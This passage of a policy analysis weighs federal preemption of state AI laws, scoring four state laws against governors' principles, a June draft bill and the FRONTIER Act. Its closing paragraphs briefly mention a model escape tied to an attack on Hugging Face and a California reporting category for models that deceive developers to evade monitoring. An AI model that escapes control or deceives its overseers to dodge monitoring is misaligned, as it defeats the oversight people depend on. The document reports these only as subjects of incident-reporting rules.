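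Congress could settle that conflict by setting a rule on when to alert parents and overriding only the state rules that contradict it. That would meet the governors' test of necessity. The possibility of such conflicts is a weak reason to suspend a whole category of state laws, because most of them do not contradict one another.

### States know local harms, but small firms pay for the differences

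State agencies often hear about harms early because residents complain to them about landlords, insurers and schools. The National Association of Attorneys General cites state protections for renters against algorithmic rent-setting, an issue where local knowledge can matter. If most large landlords in one city use the same software, tenants there may have few alternatives when rents rise, while tenants in another city hardly notice the software.

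Other harms do not depend on where people live. A chatbot that encourages a teenager in Fresno to hurt herself is just as dangerous to one in Ogden. California's officials may have learned more about the problem than Utah's, but they could share what they know with Congress. Local knowledge is therefore a good reason for states to regulate rents and electricity prices, but a weaker reason to regulate the training of a model that people use everywhere.

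Adapting to each state's rules also costs money, which is hardest on small companies. Suppose a company with $2 million in annual revenue sells tenant-screening software in 20 states and spends $6,000 a year per state keeping up with AI rules. It would spend $120,000 a year, or 6 percent of its revenue. A federal ceiling would help the company much more than a federal floor, which would save it little because it would still have to check whether each state had gone further.

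The governors' sixth AI principle is that rules should not keep smaller companies out of the market, but their federalism policy would preserve the differences between state laws that raise those companies' costs.

But the June draft would not help the company in Provo either. Tenant screening is a use of AI, so the company would still face 20 sets of rules. The frontier laws that the draft would suspend apply only to developers that train enormous models. The draft would help some smaller developers, because it would also override California's law on disclosing training data, which applies to developers of any size. Still, the argument about small firms supports preempting laws on use much better than it supports the draft's preemption.

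### States can try different rules, but one large state can set policy for all

NASCIO, the association of state technology officials, defends state AI laws by calling states "laboratories of democracy." The phrase goes back to a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that a state could try an experiment "without risk to the rest of the country."

That condition holds reasonably well for laws on how AI is used. If Colorado makes lenders explain automated decisions and Wyoming does not, researchers can compare what happens to borrowers in the two states. If Colorado's rule makes loans scarcer without correcting many errors, Wyoming can decline to copy it.

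Laws on development are poor experiments by comparison. A developer normally sells the same model everywhere, so people in Wyoming also get the benefits and drawbacks of California's rule, and researchers have no unaffected states to compare with California. They can still learn whether companies file useful reports, but they cannot easily tell whether the law made models safer.

Wyoming's voters have no say in California's rule, but the Supreme Court has allowed large states this kind of influence. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise almost all the pork Californians eat. Unlike in *Harris*, Congress had not barred states from regulating the matter.

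Congress can give Wyoming's voters a say by passing a national law. The governors' federalism policy would allow such a law for a national problem, but California could still enforce its stricter rules, so large states would keep much of their influence. Anyone who sees that influence as the main problem will want a federal ceiling on state rules and will reject this part of the policy.

Politicians' views on overriding state law may depend on who holds power in Washington. Cox told Stateline he was proud that some Republicans still believed in federalism "even when the president is doing things that they want." After their midterm gains, Democrats may face a similar choice if their leaders propose a strict national AI law that overrides state rules written by Republicans.

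### The criticism that government does not understand AI

Charles, writing for the conservative website Townhall, criticized the governors for demanding a say in regulating AI while admitting that they don't understand it. He reproduced a social media post that said four governors had acknowledged that government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it, but he quoted no governor making that admission.

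The criticism has some force, because legislators who misunderstand a technology can write rules that cost a lot and protect nobody.

But Congress is part of government too, so the admission is a reason to prefer rules that are easy to correct, not evidence that Washington should regulate in the states' place. If Colorado gets its rules for lenders wrong, borrowers elsewhere are mostly unaffected, and Colorado's legislature can fix the law the next year. A mistaken federal ceiling would apply to everyone, and Congress is slower to amend its laws.

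The best reply is that different rules require different knowledge. Legislators mainly need to understand lending, which states have regulated for generations, to make a lender remove a stranger's debt from a borrower's record. Officials deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release need to understand how it might fail, and few states could hire enough people who do. The criticism is therefore much stronger against state rules on AI development than against state rules on AI use, which is roughly the distinction the governors make.

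### Four laws under the tests and the bills

California's SB 53 is the most vulnerable of the state laws the governors might want to defend. It regulates frontier developers, so the June draft would suspend it for three years. Under the governors' tests, Congress could write national rules on the same subject because the risk is national, but California should be able to keep any stricter provisions. The FRONTIER Act might spare SB 53, depending on what counts as a "new" obligation.

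The June draft seems likely to override only part of Colorado's SB 26-189, on automated decisions, though Bullock lists it among the laws that the draft would almost certainly override. The draft leaves to the states what happens after software is deployed, such as a lender explaining why it refused a car loan or having a person reconsider the decision. But it would probably override Colorado's requirement that developers give their business customers information about training data, since Trahan's office says it would override California's similar disclosure law. The FRONTIER Act would probably override neither part, because neither concerns catastrophic risk.

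Illinois's HB 3773, on hiring, is the safest of the four from federal override. It forbids employers to use AI that discriminates and requires them to tell workers when they use AI, but it does not regulate how developers build the software. Even if a large employer trained its own hiring model, Illinois could regulate how that employer treated applicants. Overriding the law would also fail the governors' tests, since states have enforced their own rules against job discrimination for decades. The 1964 federal ban on job discrimination follows the governors' preferred model, because it sets a minimum and lets states give workers more protection.

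California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, should mostly survive. An operator can display a notice, schedule a reminder to take a break or refer a user to a crisis line without retraining its model. The rule against sexual content for minors is less certain to survive. If a filter were not enough and the operator had to retrain its model, a court that followed Bullock's reading could treat the rule as a regulation of development. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same problem with chatbot laws in general. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem by leaving states free to protect minors.

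| Law | Would overriding it pass the governors' tests? | Does it survive the June draft? | Does it survive the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), frontier models | Only if California could keep stricter rules | No, for three years | Unclear, depends on the meaning of "new" |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado), automated decisions | Probably not | Mostly, but probably without the developers' disclosures | Probably |
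| HB 3773 (Illinois), hiring | No | Yes | Yes |
| SB 243 (California), companion chatbots | Probably not, because states have not proved unable to act | Mostly, but the content rule is uncertain | Probably |

The three laws on AI use are therefore safer under either bill than under the White House's framework, which could override one as an "undue burden."

Overriding SB 53 would bring gains as well as losses. The June draft would require audits of frontier developers twice a year, while California requires none. It would also require developers to report some incidents before anyone was hurt. These would probably include the theft of a model's weights and an escape like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

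But the draft omits California's category for models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, and it would exempt developers with $50 million or less in annual revenue from reporting. A small laboratory with a powerful model would not have to report incidents to the federal government, and California could not require reports until the three years were over. Under the governors' test on stricter standards, California could keep its own reporting rule for the laboratories that federal law exempts.
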